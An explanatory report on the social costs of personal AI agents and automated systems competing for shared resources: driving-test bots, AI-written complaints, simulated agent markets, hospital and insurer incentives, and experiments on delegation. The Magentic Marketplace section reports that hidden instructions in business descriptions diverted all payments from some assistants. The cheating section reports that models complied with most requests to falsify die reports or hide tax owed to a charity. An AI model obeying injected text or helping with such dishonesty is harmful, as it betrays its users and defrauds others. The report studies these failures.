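If Pigou's two roads were two service centres, a single dispatcher, like the planner in that example, would cut the average time from an hour to 45 minutes. Two dispatchers splitting the customers equally would cut it to 46.7 minutes, and ten would cut it to 55. With a separate agent for every customer, it would stay at an hour. As with fleets of self-driving cars, a dispatcher with more customers has more reason to spread them out. Personal assistants are therefore likely to cause more delay than a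 few large booking services would.

### The race for driving tests

British driving tests are a well-documented case of automated booking. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into car driving test waiting times* (2025) reports that the average wait rose from just over five weeks in February 2020 to 22 weeks in September 2025. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs the tests, lost about 1.1 million of them to the pandemic and then struggled to recruit examiners while demand grew. Its £62 fee for a weekday test has not changed since 2009 and does not cover the cost of about £86. Software did not cause the shortage of tests, but some learners used it to get around the wait.

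Learners can pay for a cancellation checker, which searches the booking site and either tells them about a free slot or tries to book it. Resellers book slots in the names of learners whose licence numbers they hold, sometimes without the learners' knowledge, and sell the slots to other learners for up to £500. A checker that makes bookings is close to an agent in the sense used here, and its user is the learner, whereas a reseller's program works for the reseller. Both are probably simple scripts, since reloading a page and filling in a form does not require a language model.

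Requests to the booking site, which the National Audit Office treats as one sign of bot activity, rose from about 10 million a day in September 2024 to about 50 million a day in September 2025. At the end of that month, the site had 32,660 open slots for the next 24 weeks, which meant about 1,500 daily requests for each slot. Of the 21,656 people who answered a DVSA call for evidence, 31% said they had used a reseller. Learners who had used a reseller may have been more inclined to answer, so the share among all learners could be lower.

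A bot that wins a slot mostly takes it from another learner, and the £500 is largely a transfer from the learner to the reseller. Learners as a group lose out because of the competition for slots. Heavy traffic makes the 18-year-old booking system unstable and keeps people from using it. Some learners book before their first lesson, or at a test centre they don't intend to use, because they expect to change the booking later. Booking early helps each of them individually, but it fills the calendar and gives others a reason to do the same. DVSA regards early booking as a symptom of the long waits. The pass rate shows no sign that more learners turn up unprepared. It was 49% in 2024–25, compared with an average of about 48% over the decade.

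A checker may also help by finding a late cancellation and filling a slot that would otherwise go unused. Learners cancelled 84,901 tests in 2024–25, but nobody knows how often this happens, because DVSA cannot tell how many cancelled slots other learners take.

DVSA first tried anti-bot software, which worked for a while, but the bots' developers quickly found ways around new measures. Similarly, the crawlers on git.kernel.org began solving the calculation meant to stop them. DVSA also closed 880 business accounts between January and September 2025 for breaking its rules.

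The government then changed the law. According to DVSA's *End of the road for unofficial driving test booking services* (2026), it has been illegal since 12 May 2026 for anyone but the learner to book their test. A learner can now change a booking at most twice, down from six times, and since 9 June can move it only to one of the three nearest centres. These limits make a slot harder to resell whether a person or a bot booked it, so they don't depend on telling the two apart.

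The ban covers helpful software as well as harmful software. DVSA's *Changes to the driving test booking rules* (2026) confirms that apps which only look for cancellations break the terms of use. Driving instructors can no longer swap slots so that the pupils who are most ready go first. In *Next steps for changes to the driving test booking service*, DVSA acknowledges that instructors were split over the change but says most learners wanted full control. In *New driving test booking rules*, DVSA reports that it has since barred 1,178 licence numbers from online booking, suspended seven business accounts and asked Apple and Google to remove apps.

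It is hard to tell how much this has helped. Nation.Cymru's *Driving test waits in Wales hit record high* still gives an average wait of almost 22 weeks in England and Scotland after the new rules. In October 2026, Jervis's *Driving test wait times finally dip below 20 weeks* attributed the shorter waits to examiners carrying out roughly 2.16 million tests over the past year, up from 1.84 million in 2024–25. Even a perfect ban on bots would not add any tests, although it could make access fairer and stop people from booking slots they don't need.

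### Complaints that take seconds to write

Companies and public bodies also receive large numbers of AI-written complaints. In most of the reported cases, the chatbot is not acting as an agent, because a person asks it to write the complaint and then sends it. The work still shifts to the recipient, as it does with agents, because the complaint takes almost no effort to write but someone has to read it. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), reporting on an article in The Guardian, says that researchers at the Hertie School in Berlin, the Cooperative AI Foundation and GovAI call swamping public bodies with AI-written requests "agentic flooding".

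Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026), based on the same article, cites the head of an association of council lawyers, who says that complaints to British councils used to be about two pages long and are now mostly about ten times that. The longest she knows of is 200 pages. Many complaints cite laws from other countries or cases that do not exist, and councils get no extra money to handle them. These are the impressions of people who handle complaints, and nobody has measured the change across the country.

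Complaints and requests have also increased. The European Ombudsman (2026), who investigates complaints about EU institutions, attributes part of a steep rise to AI tools that suggest the office to people looking for help. The Australian Financial Complaints Authority told Capital Brief that irrelevant or inaccurate AI-written material can slow its work (*AI slop is clogging up Australia's financial complaints system*).

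| Body | Number | Change | Known link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Ombudsman | 3,490 complaints in 2025 | Up 54% on 2024 | AI tools recommend the office |
| Australian Financial Complaints Authority | More than 30,000 complaints in the first quarter of 2026 | Up 23% on a year earlier | More consumers use AI to complain |
| Transport for London | 4,769 information requests in 2025–26 | Up 5% on the previous record | More appeals look AI-written |
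| British employment tribunals | 14,000 new single claims from April to June 2026 | Up 28% on a year earlier | One employer's account |

None of these figures shows how much AI contributed to the rise. Rosenbaum, in *Generative complaints*, asked a dozen British complaints bodies for their monthly figures and found a recent upsurge at the main ones, but cautions that direct evidence of AI's role is limited. The European Ombudsman's inquiries grew by 19%, much less than its complaints, perhaps because many of the new complaints fell outside its powers or because its staff could not keep up.

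More complaints are not necessarily bad. The Citizen's *AI is dumping 150-page complaints on finance ombud's desk* reports that South Africa's financial ombud, which now receives very long AI-written complaints, decided about half of credit complaints in the consumer's favour in 2024 and recovered R328 million. People with a good case who could not have written it up themselves gain a lot from a chatbot. Companies may also treat customers better if they expect more complaints.

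The effort of writing a complaint used to work like Naor's entry fee, because people complained only when the matter was worth an evening's work. But it raised no money, and it kept out people who found writing difficult, however good their case. Now that chatbots have removed that effort, complaints bodies need another way to decide which cases deserve their staff's time. Charging people to complain would deter those with little money, who may need an ombudsman most.

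Limits on length avoid this problem. An extra 18 pages rarely make a complaint stronger and may hide its point, so a limit does little harm to the complainant and saves the reader a lot of work. According to UA.News' *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints*, some ombudsmen are introducing such limits, and one MP's office no longer answers automated letter campaigns. The Queensland Ombudsman's *Risks to be aware of when using AI for complaints* (2026) offers advice to people who use chatbots. Britain's information regulator says an AI-drafted request is still a request, but it lets authorities refuse some requests, such as nearly identical repeats. Length limits reduce the work per complaint but not the number of complaints, and agents that file complaints for their users could raise that number much further.

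### When the customer's agent meets the company's agent

Some British councils are considering using AI to summarise long letters and draft replies. If software both sends and answers requests, staff time matters less, and the result depends on how the two sides' programs interact. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), at Microsoft and Arizona State University, built a simulated market to study this in *Magentic Marketplace*.

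Each customer in the simulation has an assistant agent and each business has a service agent, both run by language models. A typical customer wants one to three dishes from a Mexican restaurant that also has, say, outdoor seating and live music. The assistant searches a directory, writes to restaurants, receives offers and pays for one. A second version replaces the restaurants with building contractors. The larger markets have 100 customers and 300 businesses, all fictional.

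If an order meets every requirement, the customer gains a fixed value, twice the average price of the items, minus the price paid. If anything is missing, the customer gets no value but still pays. Bansal and colleagues add up these gains and losses across customers and call the total consumer welfare. It leaves out what businesses earn, so an assistant that haggles a restaurant down by a dollar raises consumer welfare by a dollar without changing social welfare.

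Assistants based on the leading models of the time did fairly well. Even with an ordinary search tool, they did better than picking at random among businesses that sold the right items, or picking the cheapest of them without checking for extras such as live music. When the researchers gave each assistant the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total.

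When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, consumer welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on a setting that allowed little reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did not make better purchases.

Depending on the model and the market, assistants accepted the first offer they received in 60 to 100% of cases, and the third hardly ever. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, although it was only 4.5 times for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where it chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. They conclude that speed matters more than quality. The figures are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because they don't show how often assistants turned down a better offer that came late. But an assistant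 that pays before a second offer arrives cannot compare the two, so some good offers would very likely lose.

Bansal and colleagues attribute the lost welfare to the agents' mistakes rather than to conflicting incentives. An assistant that accepts the first offer fails its own user, and the remedy is a better assistant. All the models they tested are now more than a year old, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. The simulation provides little evidence about customers who harm one another, because its measure of welfare subtracts nothing when a restaurant or another customer is kept waiting.

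Hasty assistants could still set businesses against each other. If the first reply usually wins, each restaurant gains by answering faster than its rivals, even if it has to spend money on speed instead of food. Once they all answer faster, none has an advantage, and customers are no better off. Businesses could also profit from deceiving the assistants. Bansal and colleagues had some businesses advertise fake awards or hide instructions to the assistant in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted these tricks almost completely, but with GPT-4o and two smaller models, hidden instructions often diverted every payment to the dishonest business.

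The race for speed would be fairly easy to stop. If every assistant collected offers for a minute before comparing them, a restaurant would gain nothing by replying in one second instead of fifty. An assistant that waited would also serve its own user better, so no one would have to sacrifice anything for others.

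## What happens in health care when each patient, hospital or insurer is served by its own agent?

Health care also has waiting lists, which depend on the choices of hospitals and insurers as well as patients. Hospitals decide when to accept ambulances and which patients to share with other hospitals, and insurers decide which treatments to cover and which bills to pay. Most of the evidence on what happens when each pursues its own interests is about people and institutions without AI agents. The exception is billing, where American hospitals and insurers already use AI against each other.

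### Patients who choose the same hospital

A patient who picks the hospital with the shortest wait makes that wait longer for others. Knight and Harper (2013), in *Selfish routing in public services*, modelled this as a road network. Patients from several areas each choose a hospital or opt out of public treatment, for instance by paying for a private operation. Patients who choose a hospital have to travel there and then spend time on the waiting list and in bed. The expected time grows as more patients choose the same hospital. Opting out carries a fixed penalty, which is larger the more the operation is worth. With one area and one hospital, the model is much like Pigou's example, with the hospital as the short road and opting out as the long one.

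As on the roads, the price of anarchy is highest at a medium level of demand. When there are few patients, the hospital has room for them and their choices do no harm. As demand grows, patients keep joining until the wait is as bad as going without care, and the relative loss peaks when demand is just high enough for this to happen. Any further patients go without care whether they or a planner decide, so the price of anarchy falls back towards 1. Knight and Harper conclude that patient choice does harm in a system that copes with demand, but little damage in one that is already overwhelmed. Patients in an overwhelmed system can still fare badly, since a low price of anarchy only means that a planner could not do much better.

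Knight and Harper applied the model to knee replacements in Wales, using records from 2008 to 2010 for 14 hospitals and 22 areas. England had just given all patients a free choice of hospital, and the First Minister of Wales had called such choice irrelevant there. Knight and Harper describe the price of anarchy at the demand of that period as high but give no exact figure. It was probably high because about 9.7 patients a day needed the operation and the hospitals had beds for about 8.9, which put Wales close to the point where the price of anarchy peaks. The bed numbers are rough because different specialties share wards.

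The model leaves out improvements hospitals make to attract patients. It also assumes that patients know every hospital's waiting time, which few real patients do. An agent that compared all 14 hospitals would make its user more like the patients in the model. This could increase the loss by sending more people to the best hospital, or reduce it by moving people away from a famous hospital they would have chosen out of habit.

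Agents could also book more appointments than their users need, as some learner drivers did with driving tests. If an agent booked appointments at three clinics and cancelled two the day before, its user would lose nothing, but other patients would wait longer or the clinics' staff would sit idle. A limit on how many appointments each patient can hold would prevent this.

### Hospitals that turn patients away

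Hospitals can also shift crowding onto each other. *Measuring the Price of Anarchy in Critical Care Unit Interactions* (Knight, Komenda and Griffiths, 2017) models two intensive care units in South Wales, one with 8 beds and one with 16. Each unit chooses how full it must be before it diverts new patients, and tries to keep its occupancy close to a target such as 80%.

In one calculation by Knight and colleagues, the small unit diverts patients once it has 6 and the large unit once it has 12. Together they treat 3.21 of the 3.74 patients who arrive on an average day. If the small unit diverts patients once it has just one patient, the large unit gets busier, but the two together treat only 2.36 a day. These thresholds are illustrative and do not describe what the hospitals did. Knight and colleagues find that a well-chosen occupancy target can align each unit's interest with treating as many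 patients as possible. A target of 100% would also do this, but full units have to refuse many patients.

Crowded emergency departments can ask the ambulance service to take patients elsewhere, and the service may agree if a neighbouring department is still accepting diverted ambulances. Deo and Gurvich (2011), in *Centralized vs. Decentralized Ambulance Diversion*, modelled two departments that each want to keep their own waiting times short. In their model, each department asks for diversion even when it is empty, so that it never has to take the other's overflow. Kellogg Insight's *When Hospitals Turn Away Ambulances* explains that the service then diverts no ambulances, and one department can have free capacity while patients wait a long time at the other.

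A planner could shorten the waits considerably, but the best plan for patients overall might make one department worse off and so give it a reason to object. Deo and Gurvich propose a simpler rule that comes close to the best plan and leaves neither department worse off. The ambulance service can apply it without knowing exactly how many patients will arrive or how long they will stay. In 2009 Massachusetts became the first state to ban diversion, according to *Ambulance diversion and ED destination by race/ethnicity*. If two departments were already blocking each other as in the model, a ban would do no harm, but patients would still not benefit from free capacity nearby.

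*Centralized Ambulance Destination Determination* (Bains, Breyre and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial in San Francisco in 2020 and 2021. A doctor and a senior paramedic at a central desk used live data to choose among 11 emergency departments for ambulance patients in stable condition. Surges of ambulances at the busiest hospitals fell from 1.43 a day to 0.33 while the desk's instructions were binding, but hospitals across the city spent more time on diversion. The COVID-19 pandemic may explain part of both changes, and the desk influenced the destination in only 17% of the calls with complete records. The trial gives some evidence that a coordinator can spread patients more evenly, but it doesn't show that patients waited less.

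People made all the decisions in San Francisco, and the two hospital models include no AI agents. Software that managed diversion for a single hospital would have the same reason to protect that hospital from its neighbour's overflow.

### Kidneys that stay within one hospital

Many patients who need a kidney have a friend or relative who would give them one but has the wrong blood or tissue type. Kidney exchange lets these patients swap donors. The simplest swap involves two patient-donor pairs, and each donor gives a kidney to the other pair's patient. National platforms look for swaps among pairs from many hospitals, which gives hard-to-match patients a better chance. A hospital can also arrange swaps among its own patients, and it gains most from keeping the pairs that are easiest to match.

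Suppose a hospital has two easy-to-match patient-donor pairs that can swap kidneys with each other, which guarantees two transplants. If it sends them to a national platform, each patient has an 80% chance of getting a kidney, for an average of 1.6 transplants. But each pair adds 1.5 transplants to the platform's total, because its donor can help a patient whom few others could, and that patient's donor can then give to someone else. Sharing both pairs would therefore produce 3 transplants instead of 2. The hospital's own patients would get 0.4 fewer, though, so a hospital that cares only about them would keep the pairs.

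As a remedy, Itai Ashlagi and Alvin Roth proposed in 2014 a platform that considers only exchanges in which every patient whom a hospital could have matched on its own gets a kidney. In the example, the hospital's two patients would then be certain of a transplant, so the hospital would lose nothing by sharing them. Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues (2019), in *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange*, object that this idea comes from a model in which all the pairs are present at once. In reality, pairs arrive over time, and a hospital could still get too little in return for an especially useful donor.

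American hospitals keep many pairs to themselves, according to transplant records. Of about 800 exchange transplants a year, 62% involved a patient and donor from the same hospital. In these internal swaps, easy-to-match patients often received kidneys from easy-to-match donors. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that fixing the market's problems would add between 240 and 500 transplants a year. The estimate depends on their model of how many transplants a larger pool would make possible, but they built the model from the largest platform's records and matching rules. Each transplant also saves Medicare, the public insurer that covers nearly all patients with kidney failure, about $270,000 compared with dialysis.

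To correct the incentive, Agarwal and colleagues would give hospitals points for the number of extra transplants each pair makes possible, with a small adjustment. In the example, the hospital would earn credit worth three transplants for its two pairs, one more than it could arrange alone. It could use the extra credit for one of its hard-to-match patients.

Points would not solve the whole problem, because each hospital bears most of the cost of taking part in a national exchange but gets only a fraction of the benefit. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also suggest paying hospitals more for taking part, or requiring them to do so. Under certain assumptions, a requirement could recover most of the lost transplants. Hospitals would not all have to use the same platform, since the country has enough patients for two or three.

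This evidence is about hospitals, not AI agents. An agent told to find kidneys for one hospital's patients would have the same reason to keep the easy-to-match pairs, and better matching software might help it find more of them.

### The arms race over medical bills

American insurers often require doctors to get approval, called prior authorization, before a treatment. After the treatment, insurers pay according to codes for the patient's illness and the complexity of the care. Hospitals use AI to write approval requests and to document care in more detail, which can justify codes that pay more. Insurers use AI to review the requests and to find bills they think are too high.

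Suppose a hospital and an insurer can each use AI for $1 million a year. If the hospital uses it, the insurer pays the hospital $5 million more, and if the insurer uses it, the insurer pays $5 million less. The table shows how much each side gains or loses, in millions of dollars, compared with neither using AI.

| Who uses AI | Hospital | Insurer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
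| Hospital only | +4 | −5 | −1 |
| Insurer only | −5 | +4 | −1 |
| Both | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Each side is $4 million better off with AI whatever the other does, so both buy it and end up worse off than if neither had. The example assumes that the original bills were correct and that AI saves no staff time. If it saved each side more than $1 million in staff time, both would end up better off. Whether both sides gain therefore depends mainly on whether AI saves more work than it creates.

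Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) draws largely on a closed workshop with insurers, hospitals, technology firms and officials. Several participants described "bot wars", in which automated messages go back and forth over the same request. Each round costs an insurer an estimated $40 to $50 and the doctor's side $20 to $30, so three rounds cost $180 to $240 in total. If AI halved the cost of a round but doubled the number of rounds, it would save nothing. The report found no evidence so far that AI reduces the average cost once the price of the software is included.

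Insurers also have a reason to refuse too often. A medical practice spends an average of $25 reworking a refused claim, according to *AI as Administrative Infrastructure* (2026), while the insurer avoids paying for the treatment if its refusal stands. According to the Peterson Health Technology Institute, insurers initially refuse about one in ten requests. In Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare, patients and doctors appeal only 12% of refusals but win 82% of those appeals, so about 10% of all refusals are overturned on appeal.

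AI that makes appeals almost free could help some of those 88 patients get care they are entitled to. Probably fewer than 82% of them would win, since doctors are likely to appeal the strongest cases first. More appeals would also give insurers less reason to refuse valid requests, so some of the extra work may be worthwhile. Insurers can defend prior authorization with estimates that it reduces spending on care and drugs by as much as 5%, but these estimates do not show whether the care it prevents was unnecessary.

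The dispute over billing is sharper. After one group of hospitals began using AI scribes, which turn conversations during visits into medical notes, it billed 7% more visits by established patients at the second-highest level of complexity and 5% more at the highest. Revenue rose by an average of $1,004 a month for each clinician, according to a report by the research firm KLAS that Peterson Health Technology Institute cites. The scribe's maker, Suki, offers the report on its website and has an interest in a high figure. PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill* reports an estimate by Blue Cross Blue Shield, an association of insurers, that using AI to code medical bills may have added more than $2 billion to claims nationwide.

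The American Hospital Association's (AHA) *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the accusation unsubstantiated and says that hospital patients are sicker because the population is ageing and simpler cases now go to outpatient clinics. It cites a 5% rise between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, a standard measure of how ill patients are. This is weak evidence against the insurers, because hospitals calculate the index from the codes they assign, so more thorough coding would raise it even if patients were no sicker. AHA also accuses insurers of exaggerating illness when doing so increases their payments, and cites a report by Medicare's advisory commission that such coding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to Medicare Advantage plans.

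Insurers have responded by "downcoding", which means paying a bill as if the care had been simpler. AHA says insurers often do this automatically, without looking at the medical record, and many insurers reverse the decision on appeal. Roy and S K report that hospitals say they need AI to fight back. Sachin Jain, who heads the insurer SCAN Group, told Becker's that the contest is "absolute madness" (*Where payers stand in the ‘AI arms race’ with providers*).

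Hospitals and insurers both expect AI to save them money. The Daily Record's *Insurers and hospitals turn to new AI for age-old battle* (2026) reports that HCA Healthcare, the largest publicly traded hospital chain in the United States, expects AI to save it $400 million in 2026. PYMNTS puts the figure for the insurer UnitedHealth at almost $1 billion. If either figure includes money that the other side loses, the sum of the two would overstate the benefit to society.

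A higher bill in itself only moves money from the insurer to the hospital, and it may be fairer if the old notes left out work that doctors had done. The clearer losses to society are the cost of the contest between hospitals and insurers and the harm to people outside it. The Peterson Health Technology Institute warns that across-the-board payment cuts hurt hospitals that never used AI to raise their bills, and that these hospitals are more often small and rural. Patients may also pay more through their share of each bill and higher premiums.

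Some of the waste comes from poor coordination and some from conflicting interests. When an insurer refuses a request because a form is incomplete, both sides would have preferred a complete form. Software that checks the insurer's rules during the patient's visit can prevent this. In a trial with Cleveland Clinic, the technology company Optum reported 68% fewer refusals for missing information and 88% fewer appeals, though these are its own figures. Common rules would also help. Four large insurers together require approval for more than 5,000 procedures, but all four require it for only 3% of them.

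Better forms do not settle a disagreement over whether a patient needs 12 or 18 sessions of physiotherapy, or remove the gain from billing a higher code. Most workshop participants favoured changing what insurers pay, for example by cutting the price of the highest codes at practices where their use suddenly jumps. This would make escalation less profitable, but it would also penalise a practice whose patients really had become sicker.

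These reports describe AI in real use, but not all of the systems are agents. An AI scribe that drafts notes for a doctor to approve is not an agent in the sense used here, but a program that cuts payments without anyone checking is much closer to one. None of these sources gives an independent measurement of the total loss, and most of the figures come from organisations with a stake in the dispute.

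### Who gets the bed

Most of the models so far treat one person's trip or place in a queue as worth the same as another's. This is a poor assumption in health care, because some patients need treatment far more than others. Knight and colleagues measure the welfare of the two intensive care units by the number of patients they treat, which can favour patients who need treatment less.

Suppose a hospital unit has one free bed for ten days. It could admit one patient who needs the bed the whole time, raising that patient's chance of survival from 20% to 70%. Or it could admit five patients in turn, for two days each, raising each one's chance from 95% to 97%. Admitting the one patient would save 0.5 lives on average, while admitting the five would save 0.1. But a hospital that is paid a fixed amount per patient would earn more by admitting the five.

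An entry fee like the one in Naor's queue would not solve this, because it selects people who can pay rather than the sickest. Hospitals usually rank patients by need. San Francisco's ambulance desk handled only stable patients, while critically ill patients went straight to the nearest suitable hospital, even if it was busy.

Ranking patients by need creates a new problem if their own agents supply the information. Each agent can move its user up the list by exaggerating the symptoms, much as a hospital can earn more by recording a more serious illness. If most agents exaggerate, a patient whose agent reports accurately may wait behind healthier people. In San Francisco, paramedics examined each patient before deciding whether to call the desk, so the decision did not depend only on the patient's own account.

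## Do people become more selfish or more cooperative when an agent acts for them?

An agent that exaggerates its user's symptoms to get a hospital bed may be doing what the user asked. Whether people give such instructions depends partly on how delegation (letting an agent decide and act for them) affects them. Researchers have proposed two opposing hypotheses, that delegation makes people more selfish and that it makes them more cooperative.

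Delegation may make it easier for people to be selfish, because it distances them somewhat from the harm they do. Experiments in which people delegate to other people support this. In the dictator game, one player receives money and decides how much of it to give to another player, who has no say. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) cites a version in which the first player could choose a representative to make the decision. Players tended to choose representatives who gave the least, and could then blame the representatives for the result.

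The other hypothesis is that people cooperate more when they decide in advance. Someone who plays round by round may stop contributing out of fear that others will take advantage, or to get back at a player who already has. An agent that follows instructions given at the start does not act out of fear or anger, and it keeps its user from abandoning a good plan for a quick gain.

### Programming a car before the trip

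The best-known evidence that people become more cooperative comes from de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019), in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*. The computer experiments involved 1,225 volunteers, according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). Participants decided whether to run a car's air conditioning, which makes the passenger comfortable but uses energy and so harms the shared environment. Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* reports that people were more likely to turn it off when they programmed a self-driving car than when they drove themselves. This was true whether they rated themselves as selfish or selfless.

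Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* describes the follow-up experiments. People who programmed a car thought less about the immediate reward, which seems to be why they cooperated more. They still cooperated more when they could reprogram the car along the way, so the effect doesn't depend on locking them into a decision. They also adjusted their programs in response to how others behaved. The effect also appeared in an abstract game without cars. Jonathan Gratch said in the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* that the team had expected agents to make people more selfish.

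The same researchers had already found a similar effect in bargaining. *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People's Interests Are Represented* (De Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) reports four studies in which people made fairer decisions in ultimatum and negotiation tasks when an agent represented them. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Fernández Domingos and colleagues note that De Melo's team got the same result when participants simply stated in advance what they would do in each situation, with no mention of programming an agent. The effect therefore probably comes more from planning ahead than from the machine.

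The evidence on bargaining is mixed, however. Fernández Domingos and colleagues also cite three studies of negotiation and trading in which people designed agents that were more selfish than people usually are when bargaining for themselves.

### Contributing to a common target

Fernández Domingos and colleagues tested delegation in a collective-risk dilemma. Six players each started with 40 units of money and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributed at least 120 in total, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, there was a 90% chance that everyone would lose it all.

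If all six contribute 2 in every round, the group reaches the target exactly and each player keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player has a 10% chance of keeping 40, or 4 on average. The group therefore has a strong interest in reaching the target.

The researchers compared three arrangements with groups made up only of people. In the first, participants chose one of five ready-made agents to play for them. In the second, they programmed an agent by setting its first contribution and how it would respond to what the others gave. In the third, three people played alongside three agents taken from successful groups in the second arrangement.

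| Players | Number of groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 12 | 67% |
| Six agents chosen from a list | 15 | 87% |
| Six agents programmed by their users | 8 | 88% |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 69% |

Delegating groups did better, but the experiment was too small to be sure that delegation was the reason. Even with both delegating arrangements combined, a gap at least this large in favour of delegation would occur about one time in six if delegation made no difference. The all-human groups also came from an earlier experiment, so people weren't randomly assigned to delegate or play in person.

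The agents that people chose are more informative. Compared with a model based on how people had played in person, participants more often picked an agent that always gave 4, and less often one that always gave nothing. The agents were named only by letters, so their names didn't suggest which was generous. In an earlier version of the paper, *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021), most participants said they wanted the group to succeed rather than to earn the most themselves.

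Participants who programmed their own agents were less generous than the success rate suggests. Only 8% wrote an agent that never contributed, but 41% wrote one that gave more when the others gave too little. Such an agent helps to rescue the group, but its user is willing to let others pay instead. Earnings also varied more among participants in all three arrangements with agents than in the groups of people without agents.

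The mixed groups did no better than the groups of people, even though the agents in them came from successful groups. In mixed groups that failed, 80% of the people thought that humans had contributed more than the agents, although the agents had contributed very slightly more. This fits the machine penalty, people's tendency to cooperate less with machines than with each other. According to *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, agents built on language models can avoid the penalty by behaving fairly, but not by behaving selfishly or altruistically.

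A larger experiment makes delegation look less helpful. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) put 460 people in groups of four with a target of 80. Each player started with 40, and a fair share was 20. The researchers reduced a group's chance of losing everything if it missed the target to 50%, so players who all contributed nothing would keep 20 each on average, the same as if they all contributed a fair share. Some groups could choose only between 0, 2 and 4 in each round, while others could choose any whole number from 0 to 4.

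With three choices, groups that delegated contributed more than groups that played in person, but did not reach the target significantly more often. With five choices, 91% of the groups that played in person reached the target, compared with about half of those that delegated.

People who delegated contributed something in more rounds than people who played in person, so selfishness does not explain the failures. The delegating groups had trouble hitting the target. Suppose the target is 80, and the agents in one group give 84 in total while those in another give 76. The average meets the target, but the second group falls short and may lose everything. People who see in round nine that they are 4 short can make up the difference, but an agent can do so only if its user planned for this beforehand.

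Participants then played an unannounced second game, and those with agents could reprogram them first. Among participants with agents, those whose group had failed raised their contributions much more than those whose group had succeeded. In groups without agents, contributions tended to be lower after failure than after success, although only seven of these groups had failed. Delegation may therefore make people more forgiving, perhaps because they see a badly programmed agent more as a mistake than as a betrayal.

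### Cheating through an agent

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) found a very different effect. In the main task, participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and reported them, earning one cent for reporting a 1, two cents for a 2, and so on. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents, while one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

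Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others let a simple program report for them and instructed it in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule for each number, such as "if the roll is 2, report 2". Some chose a set of example reports for it to learn from. The rest set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
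|---|---|
| Themselves | About 95% |
| Through a program, with a rule for each number | About 75% |
| Through a program, by choosing example reports | About 50% |
| Through a program, by setting a dial | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain the differences by how clearly people had to spell out the lie. Writing "if the roll is 2, report 6" is hard to see as anything but cheating, while turning a dial towards profit leaves the details to the program. The figure for the dial probably exaggerates the effect, because only the position at one end counted as honest, so someone who moved it a single step was classed as a partial cheat. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into groups, and in a second study where participants could choose whether to delegate.

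Most users now instruct agents in ordinary language, so another experiment had 390 people write such instructions for both a language model and a human stand-in. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as when people wrote rules. People were not significantly more likely to ask the model to cheat than to ask the human. Vague interfaces seem to be a greater risk than delegating to a machine instead of a person.

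However, the models were much more willing to cheat than human stand-ins were. When told to report the highest number every time, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time, though all four models are now old. In a second task, participants could hide earnings from a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross, and the models complied with about 60% of requests to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, human stand-ins complied with only about 25 to 40% of requests for full cheating, even though they earned more by following instructions. The most effective remedy was to add a sentence to the user's instructions that explicitly forbade false reports.

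These experiments show that delegation can make people less honest. False die reports cost the researchers money and hidden earnings cost a charity money, but neither harmed other participants. Nobody could refuse a false report or punish it in a later round, and cheating never put a group's success at risk. Selfishness was therefore much easier than in the collective-risk dilemma, where an agent that contributes nothing may cause its own user to lose everything.

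### Bargaining with help

Bargaining lies between these cases, because each side wants a better deal but neither gets anything unless the other agrees. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played a trading game in groups of three. Each player held chips of several colours and knew what the chips were worth to them, but not to the others. On each of nine turns, one player offered a trade and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, one of them was chosen at random to make the trade.

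Trade can benefit both sides because players value the chips differently. Suppose one player offers 7 red chips for 3 green ones, and values a red chip at 2 and a green one at 6. This player gives up chips worth 14 and gets chips worth 18, a gain of 4. A partner who values red at 4 and green at 5 gets chips worth 28 and gives up chips worth 15, a gain of 13, so the trade creates a total surplus of 17.

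Every participant played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. An Advisor suggested a move, which the player could accept, change or ignore. A Coach commented on a move the player had already drafted. A Delegate made the move for the player, and only the Delegate counts as an agent in the sense used here. All three players in a group had the same kind of help, and each decided on every turn whether to use it.

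More players said they preferred the Advisor (44%) than the Delegate (19%), but only access to the Delegate significantly increased the group's total surplus. Many players did not use the Delegate on every turn, so the average gain from having access understates the gain from using it. Zhu and colleagues estimate that people who delegated gained about 1.5 times as much, but describe the evidence for this as only suggestive.

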